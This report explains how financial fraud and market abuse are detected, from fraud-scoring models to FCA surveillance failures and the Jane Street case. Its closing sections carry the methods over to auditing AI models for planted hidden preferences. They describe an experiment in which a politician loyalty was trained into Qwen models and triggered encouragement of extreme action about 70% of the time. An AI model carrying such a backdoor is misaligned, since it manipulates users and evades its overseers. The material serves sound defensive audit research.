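Investors face different costs. An investor who acts on a flag sells the shares or avoids buying them. This prevents a large loss if the company is fraudulent, but may give up a return if it is not. Beneish and Vorst found that investors gained overall from the M-Score and, at higher cut-offs, from the F-Score. The other models helped investors only among the riskiest companies.

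Several models were cost-effective for regulators, who can choose how many investigations to open. A regulator with the staff for 50 investigations can investigate only the 50 companies with the highest scores, so it pays for at most 50 false alarms, however many companies the model flags. The harm to innocent companies is also fairly small. When the SEC refuses a freedom of information request about a company, investors may infer that it is investigating the company, but Beneish and Vorst found that the resulting loss in market value was relatively low.

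Auditors who use a fraud model would have to investigate every flagged company carefully, according to an article from the Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches. If an auditor ignored a flag and the client turned out to be fraudulent, investors could use the flag against the auditor in court. Beneish ran into this problem while advising Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms. He says his model detected fraud at Andersen's client Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. But lawyers at Andersen and two other firms were unwilling to use fraud models unless they produced fewer false alarms, and he could not achieve that without catching fewer frauds.

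Beneish was comparing his own model, the M-Score, with its rivals, so the finding that it served investors best deserves some caution. The result for auditors is more convincing because it is unfavorable to the M-Score too.

### A claim of 88% detection

In *Predicting Fraud before it Happens* (2026), Joanne Horton, an accounting professor at Warwick Business School, reports that a new model correctly identifies around 88% of the companies that will go on to commit fraud, often up to four years in advance. Her article does not give a false positive rate.

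The model measures how far a company's accounts depart from Benford's law each quarter and flags the company if the departures keep growing. It is based on the theory that managers usually stretch the accounting rules for years before they break them. *Prevention is Better than Cure* (2024), a working paper on the model, reports an accuracy of 87.68%, which is the share of all companies, fraudulent and innocent, that the model classified correctly in the data used to build it. Horton described the figure in much the same way in *Forecasting Future Fraud*, an interview in Global Finance. The 88% in her article may come from a later test, since she says there that the researchers tried the model on new data.

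The working paper also tested the model on companies that the researchers had held back. It flagged 90.58% of the misreporting companies one year ahead and 74.14% three or more years ahead. But it also flagged 30% of the innocent companies, and only 36.29% of its flags were correct. Overall accuracy fell to 73.24%.

These figures imply that about 16% of the companies in the held-back sample misreported, so a model that never flagged any company would have been right about 84% of the time. The share was so high partly because the paper counts restated accounts and class actions as well as SEC cases. In a more typical example of fraud from the Kelley School of Business, 60 of 10,000 companies are fraudulent. At the error rates from the held-back sample, Horton's model would catch 54 of them and wrongly flag about 2,980 other companies, or 55 for each fraud caught. That is fewer than the 95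 per fraud in the school's own example of a newer model, but an auditor would still have thousands of innocent companies to investigate.

Horton told Global Finance that the model almost never stops flagging a company once it has started. It first flagged the computer maker HP at the end of 2010, though the misreporting didn't begin until 2015. A flag that lasts for years will catch more frauds than a test of a single year's accounts, so the two recall figures are not directly comparable.

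Other recent methods also produce many false positives. Chakrabarty, Moulton and colleagues (2025), in *Catch me if you can*, report that combining Benford's law with the F-Score gives the highest accuracy. But *Prevention is Better than Cure* cites an estimate by Beneish and Vorst that this combination has a false positive rate of 58.77%, compared with 42.83% for the earlier Benford test. Beneish also lists a rate of 49% for a 2020 method that analyses the topics in companies' writing.

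The data include only about 310 fraudulent companies over nearly four decades, so a few labelling decisions could change a model's apparent success. *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article* describes a dispute over such labels. A critic found misidentified cases in the dataset behind a fraud-prediction paper. In a 2022 erratum, the paper's authors blamed their program code, but the critic replied that the code was not the problem.

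### Estimating the frauds that nobody caught

Researchers who measure false positives count a company as innocent if no one has exposed a fraud there, so some of the false alarms may be correct. Suppose that only one fraud in three is exposed and a model flags hidden frauds as often as exposed ones. The 54,400 false alarms in Beneish's example would then include about 434 real frauds, and the ratio of false to true alarms would fall from about 250 to 1 to about 83 to 1. This would hardly improve an auditor's finances, however, because a fraud that is never exposed does not lead to a lawsuit.

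The estimate that manipulators affect about 1% of closing prices comes from detection-controlled estimation, which infers hidden manipulation from the cases that authorities caught. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš explain the method with an invented population of 50 people with high IQs and 50 with low IQs. Each group contains 10 manipulators, but the authorities catch nine in the low-IQ group and only one in the high-IQ group. Anyone who counted prosecutions would wrongly conclude that people with low IQs are nine times as likely to manipulate, and that 10% of people are manipulators instead of 20%.

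Now suppose that all the manipulators are unusually willing to take risks and nobody else is, and that this does not affect their chance of being caught. In the low-IQ half, where detection works well, nine of the 10 risk-takers are caught manipulating. The high-IQ half also has 10 risk-takers, so it probably has about nine manipulators too, even though only one was prosecuted. The estimate rises to 18%, close to the truth.

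The full method jointly estimates who manipulates and who escapes detection, so each estimate improves the other. Separating manipulation from detection requires at least one characteristic that affects only one of them.

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate that for each prosecuted instance of marking the close, about 308 to 326 others went undetected or unprosecuted. Putniņš had earlier estimated about 300 in his doctoral thesis, *Closing price manipulation and the integrity of stock exchanges* (2009). Comerton-Forde and Putniņš also found that regulators with larger budgets prosecuted more manipulation and deterred some from happening.

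Because the method assumes that hidden manipulators resemble prosecuted ones in some way, it can also cover kinds of manipulation that nobody has prosecuted. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš give the example of regulators who catch fund managers manipulating but never catch options traders. If manipulators in both groups are willing to take risks, the method can use data on the fund managers to infer how many options traders manipulate.

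### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses a natural experiment instead of a statistical model. Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including Enron. After Enron's problems became public in the autumn of 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for old frauds, and journalists and short sellers were looking too.

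Dyck and colleagues compared how often frauds came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies, counting only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001. Let F be the share of companies committing fraud, assumed to be the same in both groups. Let d be the chance that somebody exposes a fraud in normal times, and D the chance under the extra scrutiny. Then:

exposed fraud at other companies / exposed fraud at Andersen's clients = Fd / FD = d / D

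Since D cannot exceed 1, the ratio is at least as large as d, so it gives an upper limit on how much fraud comes to light in normal times. For example, if 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's clients had exposed frauds, normal scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds.

The ratio of exposed fraud to all fraud ranged from 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed to 0.52 for SEC accounting cases. The best estimate was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). Dividing the rate of exposed fraud by 0.33 suggests that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (confidence interval 7% to 14%). Even excluding clerical errors, 41% misrepresent their accounts in some way.

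"Fraud" here means alleged fraud. The companies settled the lawsuits before any court ruled on intent, because directors' insurance does not cover directors who are convicted. Dyck and colleagues removed dismissed cases and small settlements, but some of the remaining companies may have paid to end a weak claim.

The biggest uncertainty is whether Andersen's clients were like other companies. If they committed more fraud to begin with, that would explain some of the extra exposures, and the method would overestimate hidden fraud at other companies. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier studies that found Andersen's clients no more likely to restate their accounts than similar companies. They also point out that the firm's criminal conviction was for obstructing justice, not for poor auditing, and was overturned on appeal. Nervous new auditors and lawyers may also have challenged borderline accounting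 they would normally have accepted. Some of the additional allegations would then reflect lower standards of proof.

The 10% estimate also comes from around the turn of the millennium, when exposed fraud peaked on most of the measures, so it may not apply to later years. Even so, it requires far fewer assumptions about what a fraudulent company looks like than the M-Score does.

### How frauds come to light

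The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about frauds that employees, managers and owners commit against their own organisations. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements. The table shows how some of the frauds were first detected and how long they had typically lasted by then.

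| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Automated monitoring found few of the frauds, even though 49% of the organisations had some form of data monitoring. The frauds it did find had not lasted as long.

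The table includes only frauds that somebody found and handed to an investigator, often because of a tip, so it does not show what share of all frauds each method would catch. Automated monitoring may also prevent frauds, or stop them so early that nobody opens a case.

Some of the survey's advice rests on weak comparisons. ACFE says employees were more than twice as likely to submit a successful tip if their organisation had trained them to recognise fraud. Its evidence is that 71% of employees who gave tips worked at organisations with such training, but 67% of all organisations in the survey provided it. Allowing for this reduces the advantage to about 20%. ACFE also reports that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as refusing to take holidays. Without knowing how many honest employees show the same signs, a manager can't tell whether the signs are worth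 investigating.

Tips matter in large public companies too. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied all reported frauds in large American companies from 1996 to 2004. In a working-paper version, employees made 19% of the discoveries, industry regulators 16%, auditors and the media 14% each, and the SEC 6%. People whose job was to look for fraud found only 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on corporate accounts, and slightly more than half afterwards.

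Employees often know what happened without inferring it from the accounts, but they may have little reason to speak up. American law offers people who expose frauds against the government a share of the money recovered. The working paper found that these rewards affected detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits.

### Why auditors must be unpredictable

People who know what an auditor will check can hide fraud somewhere else, so the IAASB's revised fraud standard requires auditors to make what they test, when and how much somewhat unpredictable. It leaves the degree of unpredictability to their judgement, but suggests visiting sites unannounced, changing the sampling method, and examining accounts that would normally be too small to matter. Auditors can also run anomaly detection on every transaction.

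Suppose a company has 100 warehouses and its auditors visit 10 each year to count the stock. If they always visit the same 10, a manager can safely invent stock at any of the other 90. If they instead choose 10 at random each year, then without any extra work, every warehouse has a 10% chance of a visit each year and a 41% chance of at least one visit over five years.

Evidence from practice is weak but consistent with this. In the ACFE survey, the median fraud lasted 8 months at organisations that carried out surprise audits and 16 months at those that didn't, and the median loss was half as large at the organisations with surprise audits. But 52% of organisations with at least 100 employees used surprise audits, compared with 16% of smaller ones, and the larger organisations were also more likely to have each of the other controls in the survey, which may explain some of the difference.

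A fixed set of test prompts for an AI model is the equivalent of a fixed list of warehouses. Writing new prompts for each audit, and varying the languages, users and tasks, makes it harder to train the model to pass. The auditor also has to keep these choices secret from anyone at the developer who might have planted the preference.

### Auditing models without a record of proven cases

The M-Score's weights come from comparing manipulators with other companies. A developer who wanted a similar score for AI models would need models known to carry planted preferences. Researchers can create these, but a detector trained on them may learn to recognize the researchers' methods and miss those of a real attacker. Detection-controlled estimation is also unavailable for AI models, because it starts from prosecuted cases.

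Clean audits of a small number of models give only a loose upper limit on how common planted preferences are. Suppose auditors test 50 randomly chosen models and find no planted preferences. If their audits never miss, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such models carry one. If the audits catch only half of planted preferences, the limit rises to about 12%. Nobody knows how often audits catch planted preferences unlike those in experiments.

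Without an estimate of prevalence, an auditor can't turn a suspicious result into a probability or compare it with the cost threshold for an investigation. An auditor can avoid this problem by following the regulators' approach: rank models, or slices of one model's conversations, by how unusual they look and investigate as many as the budget allows. Running the same tests on models from several independent developers would also give a rough false positive rate, if most of those models are clean.

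The Andersen method could help measure what routine checks miss. Regulators could choose some deployed models by lottery for much deeper audits that include the weights, training data and change history. If routine checks found planted preferences in 1% of models and the deeper audits found them in 3%, routine checks would be catching at most about a third of the models with planted preferences. A lottery would also avoid the doubt about whether Andersen's clients were typical. The small number of models is again the difficulty. If 3% of models had a planted preference, deep audits of 20 models would have a 54% chance of finding no affected models, even if the audits detected every planted preference present.

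Tips do not require a record of earlier cases. A user sees only their own conversations, but someone who handles a model's training data may see the preference being inserted. They could report a single suspicious change without knowing how common manipulation is or how it affects the model's answers. However, far fewer people may be able to notice this than to notice fraud in a large company, and a lone attacker with the right access might leave no witnesses.

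Auditing standards also offer a way to act without knowing how common fraud is. The IAASB requires auditors to treat management override of controls as a fraud risk at every company, however trustworthy the managers seem. Auditors must test accounting entries and examine unusual transactions even if nothing has raised suspicion. An auditor of AI models could likewise treat people who can change a model's training as a risk, and check their changes at every audit.

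## How trading surveillance desks design, test and escalate alerts

Banks and brokers have to check orders and trades every day. Their software raises alerts, and a compliance team decides what to do about each one. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises this work and publishes the faults it finds.

### Designing the alerts

A surveillance desk starts with a risk assessment, which sets out how someone could abuse the market through the firm. According to the FCA's *Market Watch* (2022), a newsletter for the industry, the most effective assessments consider how each type of abuse could arise in each part of the business and each kind of asset. Some firms treated market abuse as a single risk, and others ignored a business area because it traded little. Low volume is a poor reason to ignore a market, since light trading made it easy for Koch to move High Country's closing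 price.

For each type of abuse, the desk then sets up an alert scenario, a rule describing the traces the abuse would leave in the data. The table gives simplified examples.

| Type of abuse | What the trader does | What the alert looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Insider dealing | Trades on important information that is not public | A trade before news that moves the price |
| Marking the close | Trades late in the day to set the closing price | A late trade that moves the price |
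| Spoofing | Places orders and cancels them, to suggest demand that does not exist | Large orders on one side, a trade on the other, then cancellations |
| Wash trading | Buys from themselves to make a stock look busy | A purchase and a sale with the same owner |
| Front-running | Trades ahead of a client's large order | A trade by the firm's own desk just before the client's |

These scenarios cover only schemes that somebody has thought to list. For those schemes, the desk still has to decide how large a price move or order must be to raise an alert. The FCA found that some firms used the same threshold for very different assets. The next table shows the effect of a 5% threshold, using invented volatilities and assuming daily price changes follow the bell curve.

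| Asset | Standard deviation of daily price change | Days a year with a move over 5% | Threshold at three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in a small company | 5% | 79 | 15% |
| Share in a very large company | 1.5% | 0.2 | 4.5% |
| Corporate bond | 0.8% | Practically none | 2.4% |
| Government bond | 0.5% | Practically none | 1.5% |

With the common threshold, the desk would spend much of its time on ordinary moves in small companies' shares and would almost never examine a bond. Lowering the threshold to 1.5% for everything would catch moves in bonds, but small companies' shares would then cross it on about three days in four. Separate thresholds avoid both problems but add more settings that somebody can get wrong.

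A desk also needs data on orders that never led to a trade. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares at a higher price. She places orders to buy 50,000 shares just below the market price, and other traders take these as a sign of demand and raise their bids. She sells her 1,000 shares and cancels the buy orders. The list of completed trades shows only a small, ordinary sale. The FCA found that some firms did not monitor all cancelled and amended orders.

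### One alert from trigger to decision

Most reports that UK firms send to the FCA concern insider dealing, so a hypothetical insider dealing alert shows the usual steps. A client of a London broker buys £60,000 of shares in a medium-sized company. Three weeks later another company announces a bid to take it over, the shares rise 30%, and the client has gained £18,000. The broker's software finds the news story, a price move above the threshold for that share, and a profitable purchase beforehand, so it raises an alert.

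The software finds the purchase only if it searches far enough back. A few firms checked only the 24 hours before an announcement, according to the FCA, although people may know about a takeover for weeks before it becomes public. A longer search includes more innocent trades. If clients make 40 trades in the share on a typical day, searching 30 trading days covers 1,200 trades instead of 40. The broker can keep the number of alerts manageable by limiting them to trades that made a minimum profit or were unusual for the client.

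An analyst then reviews the alert, checking whether the client has traded the share before, how large the purchase was compared with his usual trades, and whether newspapers had already reported rumours of a bid. Suppose he normally puts about £5,000 at a time into index funds and had never bought shares in an individual company. He sold most of his funds to pay for this purchase, then sold the shares on the morning after the announcement. The analyst finds no connection between him and either company.

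Some firms would have closed the alert at this point, because they escalated only cases where they could identify an obvious link between the client and the source of the information. The FCA warns against this. A link may strengthen the suspicion, but its absence is not necessarily enough to close an alert. A broker knows little about its clients' friends and relatives, so it would often miss a link that exists, but the regulator can demand telephone records and compare reports from several brokers.

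The legal test is whether the broker has a reasonable suspicion that the conduct could constitute market abuse, which is a much lower standard than proof. The law does not express it as a probability, and two careful analysts could disagree about a borderline case. Here the size and timing of the purchase and the sale of the client's other investments probably meet the test. An analyst may well close the alert, however, if her instructions tell her only to look for signs of market abuse without describing them. The FCA found that firms using such instructions sometimes handled similar alerts inconsistently.

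Once the broker has a reasonable suspicion, it must send a STOR without delay and must not tell the client. The same applies when the suspect is an employee. The FCA expects the firm to send the STOR as soon as it reasonably suspects abuse, even if a disciplinary investigation is unfinished, and the firm can send further information later.

The FCA also warns against leaving surveillance entirely to traders and salespeople. They know the market well, but they may earn money from the client under suspicion, and they could show the client what kind of trading attracts attention.

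Regulators sometimes start from the same kind of trigger. Shares in the Indian Energy Exchange fell sharply after India's electricity regulator made an announcement on 23 July 2025. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the markets regulator, then began examining trades in the shares on its own initiative, according to its *Ex-Parte Interim Order in the matter of Insider Trading by certain entities*. It received a complaint about insider trading during that examination. An alert scenario that flags only purchases before good news would miss anyone who sold, or bet on a fall, before an announcement like this one.

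### What reaches the regulator

The FCA received 3,806 STORs in 2025, of which 3,124 concerned insider dealing and 679 concerned manipulation. About 90% of the STORs involved shares. Commodities made up a small part of the total but 163 of the manipulation reports, including 43 in November. The FCA also received 302 market observations, which are reports of suspicious activity outside the STOR duty. Nearly 200 of these concerned manipulation, according to Financial Institutions News (2026).

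The total fell by 16% from the 2024 figure of 4,527 given in ACA Global's *Key Trends and Takeaways from the 2024 FCA STOR Compliance Report*. Reports of insider dealing fell by 21%, according to Hickman and Rose's *Tom Bushnell helps explain 21% drop in insider dealing STORs* (2026). These figures imply that reports of manipulation and other abuse rose from roughly 570 to 682. The EU total also fell slightly in the European Securities and Markets Authority's latest figures, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA report on STORs* (2025). The totals do not show whether a fall reflects less abuse, better filtering by firms or poorer detection.

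FCA staff assess every STOR and aim to do so within 30 days. They usually close it or open a preliminary review to collect more information, and they may pass it to a regulator abroad. These details come from the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025). The FCA took an average of 122 days to finish with a STOR in 2022, 57 days in 2023 and 80 days in 2024.

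On 30 September 2025 the FCA had 71 preliminary reviews open. It receives about ten STORs a day, so if each led to its own review, the reviews would have to last only about a week on average. It seems more likely that the FCA closes most STORs at the first stage or combines several into one review.

These figures all exclude alerts that firms closed without reporting, and FINRA's count of referrals excludes alerts that its own analysts dismissed. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the precision of the original alerts. They know even less about recall, because a fault in a firm's software can prevent an alert from appearing.

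### When silence means a fault

The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes three firms, identified only as A, B and C, whose surveillance failed for years without anybody noticing.

Firm A bought software to detect insider dealing. The software raised an alert only if a share price moved significantly and there was a news story about the company. Nobody had switched on the news feed, so the software could not raise any alerts, and the firm did not realise this for more than three years. It found out when the FCA asked about some suspicious trading for which the firm had sent no STOR.

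Firm B wrote its own surveillance software for corporate bonds. It was supposed to raise an alert whenever a bond's price moved by more than a set amount within a certain period after a trade. Because of a coding error, it did so only if the firm also traded the bond on the day the price moved. If a client bought a bond on Monday and the price jumped on Wednesday, there would be no alert unless the firm traded that bond on Wednesday.

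The error did little harm in bonds the firm traded every day. In a bond the firm traded on one day in five, the error could have suppressed about four alerts in five, unless trading picked up when the price jumped. The firm believed the software was working because it still raised a reasonable number of good alerts, some of which led to STORs. The compliance team discovered the error only after colleagues on the trading side reported a suspicious case that had raised no alert.

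Firm C allowed some clients to connect directly to a trading venue. It believed its surveillance software received all their orders, but for several years the software did not. The software continued to raise alerts about the firm's other business, which may have given false reassurance. The FCA says similar gaps have occurred elsewhere.

JPMorgan had a much larger gap of the same kind. Between 2014 and 2021, the bank failed to feed billions of order messages on one US exchange into its surveillance systems, according to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2024), which regulates US derivatives markets. The bank told the CFTC that most of the messages came from three large algorithmic trading firms, which used its access to the exchange. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2024), which supervises national banks, found gaps in the bank's surveillance on at least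 30 trading venues worldwide.

JPMorgan already checked every quarter that some of its surveillance data were complete. It excluded data that came directly from exchanges because it assumed that these came from a "golden source" and needed no testing. But the bank had failed to configure some of its feeds from the exchanges, so its data were incomplete even if the exchanges' records were accurate. Checking these data every quarter would have given it more than 25 chances to notice the missing orders over those seven years. It discovered the problem in 2021, while connecting to a new exchange.

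The OCC fined the bank $250 million, the Federal Reserve $98.2 million and the CFTC $200 million. The CFTC agreed to deduct $100 million for what the bank paid the other two regulators, so the penalties totaled about $448 million. CFTC commissioner Johnson (2024) pointed out in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action* that the bank had also settled a spoofing and manipulation case for $920 million in 2020. As part of that settlement, the bank had described improvements to its surveillance while billions of orders were still bypassing it.

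Counting alerts would have exposed Firm A's fault. If a scenario averages one alert per working day, and alerts arrive independently, the chance of five working days in a row without an alert is less than 1%. The faults at Firm C and JPMorgan call for a different check, comparing the number of orders at the exchange with the number in the surveillance system.

Neither check would have found Firm B's error, because its data and its alert numbers both looked normal. The firm needed to run the software on cases where it already knew the right answer. It could have taken a copy of its trading records, added an invented purchase followed two days later by a price jump, and checked for an alert. If a fault affects 20% of the cases a scenario should catch, a test with 20 randomly chosen cases has about a 99% chance of including at least one that the software misses. But the cases have to cover the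 firm's whole business. Firm B's software would have passed every time if the testers had invented trades only in heavily traded bonds.

In 2023 the FCA asked nine investment banks how they tested their front-running alerts. Most ran some kind of test every year, but about half concentrated on calibration, or adjusting the alerts' thresholds. That could not have switched on Firm A's news feed, corrected Firm B's code or delivered Firm C's missing orders. The FCA acknowledges that nine banks and one type of alert are a small sample. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA again warned banks about failures that had led to undetected monitoring gaps.

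### Why firms may report too much

Large penalties for missing abuse can also make the reports less useful. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this problem for banks that report suspected money laundering, and called it "crying wolf". In his model, a bank pays a fine for failing to report a case that turns out to be real, but not for reporting an innocent customer. As the fine grows, the bank reports cases it considers less suspicious, and investigators find it harder to pick out the serious ones.

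Firms apply the same cost rule to reporting a case as to investigating an alert. A firm reports if the probability of abuse exceeds the cost of a report divided by the expected penalty for not reporting. Suppose a report costs £200 to prepare and a firm has 10,000 alerts. The firm puts the probability of abuse at 30% for 100 of them, 3% for 900 and 0.3% for 9,000. The regulator has staff for 100 investigations and cannot tell which reports the firm considers strongest.

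| Expected penalty for an unreported real case | Firm reports if the probability exceeds | Reports | Real cases reported | Real cases found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 4% | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| £50,000 | 0.4% | 1,000 | 57 | About 6 |
| £500,000 | 0.04% | 10,000 | 84 | About 1 |

The highest penalty leads to reports of nearly three times as many real cases as the lowest, but the regulator finds only one of them. Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. In this example, with a £50,000 penalty, raising the cost of a report to £2,000 would bring the threshold back to 4%.

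The result depends on the regulator being unable to rank the reports. A STOR includes the firm's reasons for suspicion, so FCA staff can do much better than choosing at random. STORs also fell in 2025, so there is no sign that UK firms are reporting more and more cases to protect themselves. But they still have an incentive to do so. JPMorgan paid regulators about $448 million over orders it failed to monitor, while a firm that sends an unnecessary STOR loses little more than the time it took to write.

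### A pattern across two markets

In July 2025 SEBI accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating an index of Indian bank shares. The alleged scheme used shares, futures and options together, so a surveillance desk that examined each market separately could easily have missed it.

The index, Bank Nifty, tracks 12 bank stocks. Options on it used to expire every week, and their value on expiry day depended on the index. On 17 January 2024, an expiry day, trading in the options was 353 times as large as trading in the 12 stocks, after adjusting for how strongly the options respond to the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, many presumably guided by share prices set in the much smaller stock market. As in the VIX dispute, someone with a large position in the bigger market could profit by moving prices in the smaller one.

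SEBI sets out its case in an interim order, *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (National Stock Exchange of India, 2025). Bank shares opened lower on 17 January after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. Between 9.15 and 11.47 that morning, Jane Street bought bank shares and futures worth 43.7 billion rupees, accounting for 15% to 25% of trading in most of the stocks. Over the same period it used options to bet the equivalent of 321 billion rupees on a fall in the index, more than seven times the value of those purchases. It then sold almost all the shares and futures before the market closed.

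If the index fell by 1%, Jane Street would lose about 0.4 billion rupees on the shares and futures but gain about 3.2 billion on the options. SEBI alleges that the morning purchases held up the index, which made it cheaper to bet on a fall, and that the afternoon sales then pushed it down. The firm made 7.3 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options that day. Someone monitoring only the shares would have seen a trader losing money, which most alert scenarios don't look for.

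An innocent strategy looks partly similar. A trader who notices that options are expensive compared with the shares can buy the shares, use options to bet against the index, and earn the difference whichever way prices move. But the two positions should then be about the same size. If the options position is seven times as large as the share position, the trader is betting that the index will fall.

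SEBI began looking at Jane Street because of newspaper articles in April 2024 about an American lawsuit, in which the firm accused a competitor, Millennium, of using its secret strategy for Indian options. SEBI asked the National Stock Exchange to examine the trades that July, and the exchange reported in November. In December SEBI noticed unusual volatility on expiry days and saw that a few traders were taking by far the largest risks, so it set up a new team. The exchange sent Jane Street a warning letter in February 2025. SEBI, which says the firm continued to take very large positions, issued its order on 3 July.

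SEBI chose to examine the 30 days on which Jane Street profited most from Bank Nifty options, of which 19 were expiry days. After a minute-by-minute analysis, it kept 17 of these and added one from its earlier work. SEBI says the 17 January pattern occurred on 15 of the 18 days. On the other three, it says, the firm traded heavily near the end of the day to move the closing index, a larger version of what Koch did with High Country.

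The order states that profits were useful as an alert but are not evidence of manipulation. Selecting days by profit is a sensible way to find cases, but it makes the sample unrepresentative, because the index would tend to have moved in Jane Street's favour on its most profitable days whether or not the firm had caused the move. Comparing those days with expiry days on which the firm made similar trades and lost money would help to separate luck from influence.

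SEBI's measure of price pressure shows that Jane Street was an eager buyer, but not how far it moved the index. For each of Jane Street's trades, SEBI took the change in price from the previous trade, then added up the changes. In ICICI Bank, whose shares cost about 990 rupees, the total for that morning was +1,653 rupees. Everybody else's trades added up to −1,659, and the price fell by about 6. Jane Street's total is larger than the whole share price, so it cannot be the amount by which the firm raised that price. If a stock's price alternates between 100.00 when somebody sells and 100.05 when somebody buys, a firm that makes 1,000 of those purchases scores +50, even though the price has not risen overall.

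The direction of the trades near the close is more telling. On 10 July 2024, Jane Street held options that would gain from a fall, and it sold 28 billion rupees of shares and futures in the last hour. On 15 May 2025, after the warning letter, it held options that would gain from a rise in a different index, and it bought heavily during the last two hours. A trader reducing its risk would have done the opposite in both cases. These trades could still reflect an honest opinion about where prices were heading, and investigators would need the firm's messages or trading instructions to rule that out.

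Jane Street denies manipulation. In October 2026 its lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank stocks rose and fell regardless of its trading, and that they went up when it sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). These price movements don't settle whether Jane Street manipulated the market, because a price can rise while one firm is pushing it down if others are buying enough. SEBI's argument has the same weakness. SEBI treats a rise during Jane Street's purchases as a sign that the firm pushed prices up, and a fall as a sign that it was supporting them, so either movement would seem to confirm the accusation.

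The firm also says that two earlier surveillance reports, one by the exchange in November 2024 and one by SEBI's own surveillance department in December, found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Both covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes 17 January, the most profitable day in the case. If the firm describes the reports correctly, specialists at the exchange and at SEBI examined that day and did not find the manipulation that the new team alleged a few months later. Either they overlooked the pattern or they thought it had an innocent explanation. Jane Street has asked for the complaint that it says led SEBI to set up the new team.

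The case has moved slowly since the order. SEBI barred Jane Street from trading until it deposited 48.4 billion rupees (about $503 million at the October 2026 exchange rate), the amount SEBI considers its unlawful gain. ECGI's *Expiry day and the governance of algorithmic trading* reports that the firm paid on 14 July 2025 and that SEBI lifted the ban a week later. Jane Street had still not resumed trading in India in October 2026.

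Jane Street's appeal concerns access to documents, not the order itself. It wants order logs that identify the traders on the other side of its deals. SEBI considers their identities irrelevant because it does not allege that they colluded. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026) reports SEBI's claims that it is still investigating, that it has already handed over 10 gigabytes of data, and that Jane Street has never replied to the order. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026.

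SEBI also took action against two related entities in September 2026 over a similar scheme, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). It says they used alternating futures trades to distort the prices of smaller stocks and then profited from options on them. Once investigators have described a cross-market pattern in detail, a surveillance desk can write a scenario for it, such as one that flags traders who buy and resell the stocks in an index on the same day while holding a much larger opposite position in options.

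### AI in market surveillance

Following a scheme across several markets means combining a lot of data. *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance* (Haque, 2026) reports that AI could help firms track abuse across different instruments and trading venues. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that by December 2026 some regulators had started using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications.

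The FCA is considering AI for reviewing cases. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reports that the regulator's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in a draft speech for 22 October 2026 that AI agents could help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence, while human specialists would continue to make the difficult judgements.

An AI system that closes alerts could fail unnoticed, as Firm B's software did. Its mistakes would be among the closed alerts, while the ones it passed on might all look sensible. Reviewers could check a random sample of the closed alerts. If one in 200 deserved escalation, a sample of 600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewers could also add old cases that had led to convictions to the alerts the system reviews, but it might recognise famous ones from its training data, so invented cases would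 be a fairer test.

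## Experiments with preferences planted in models on purpose

A surveillance desk can test its software by adding an invented suspicious trade to its records and checking whether an alert appears. Researchers test audits of AI models in a similar way, by training a hidden preference into a model and counting how often an audit finds it. Because they know which preference they planted, they can measure the audit's recall, which nobody can do for preferences that may be hidden in deployed models. They also run the audit on an untouched copy of the model to measure how often the audit raises a false alarm.

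Researchers call these models "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. The research agenda that Forethought summarises includes building more of them to represent different kinds of secret loyalty. But detailed instructions for planting a preference would also help an attacker. In an online discussion of Forethought's summary, a researcher who co-wrote the agenda suggested publishing the tests of these models without describing how the models were made.

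### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to a politician in three versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They checked that it worked using new conversations from an AI model that had not helped produce the training data. The table shows how often each version encouraged extreme action. The last row shows a less selective version that they trained for comparison.

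| Model | Right politician, condition present | Right politician, condition absent | Extreme user, another politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
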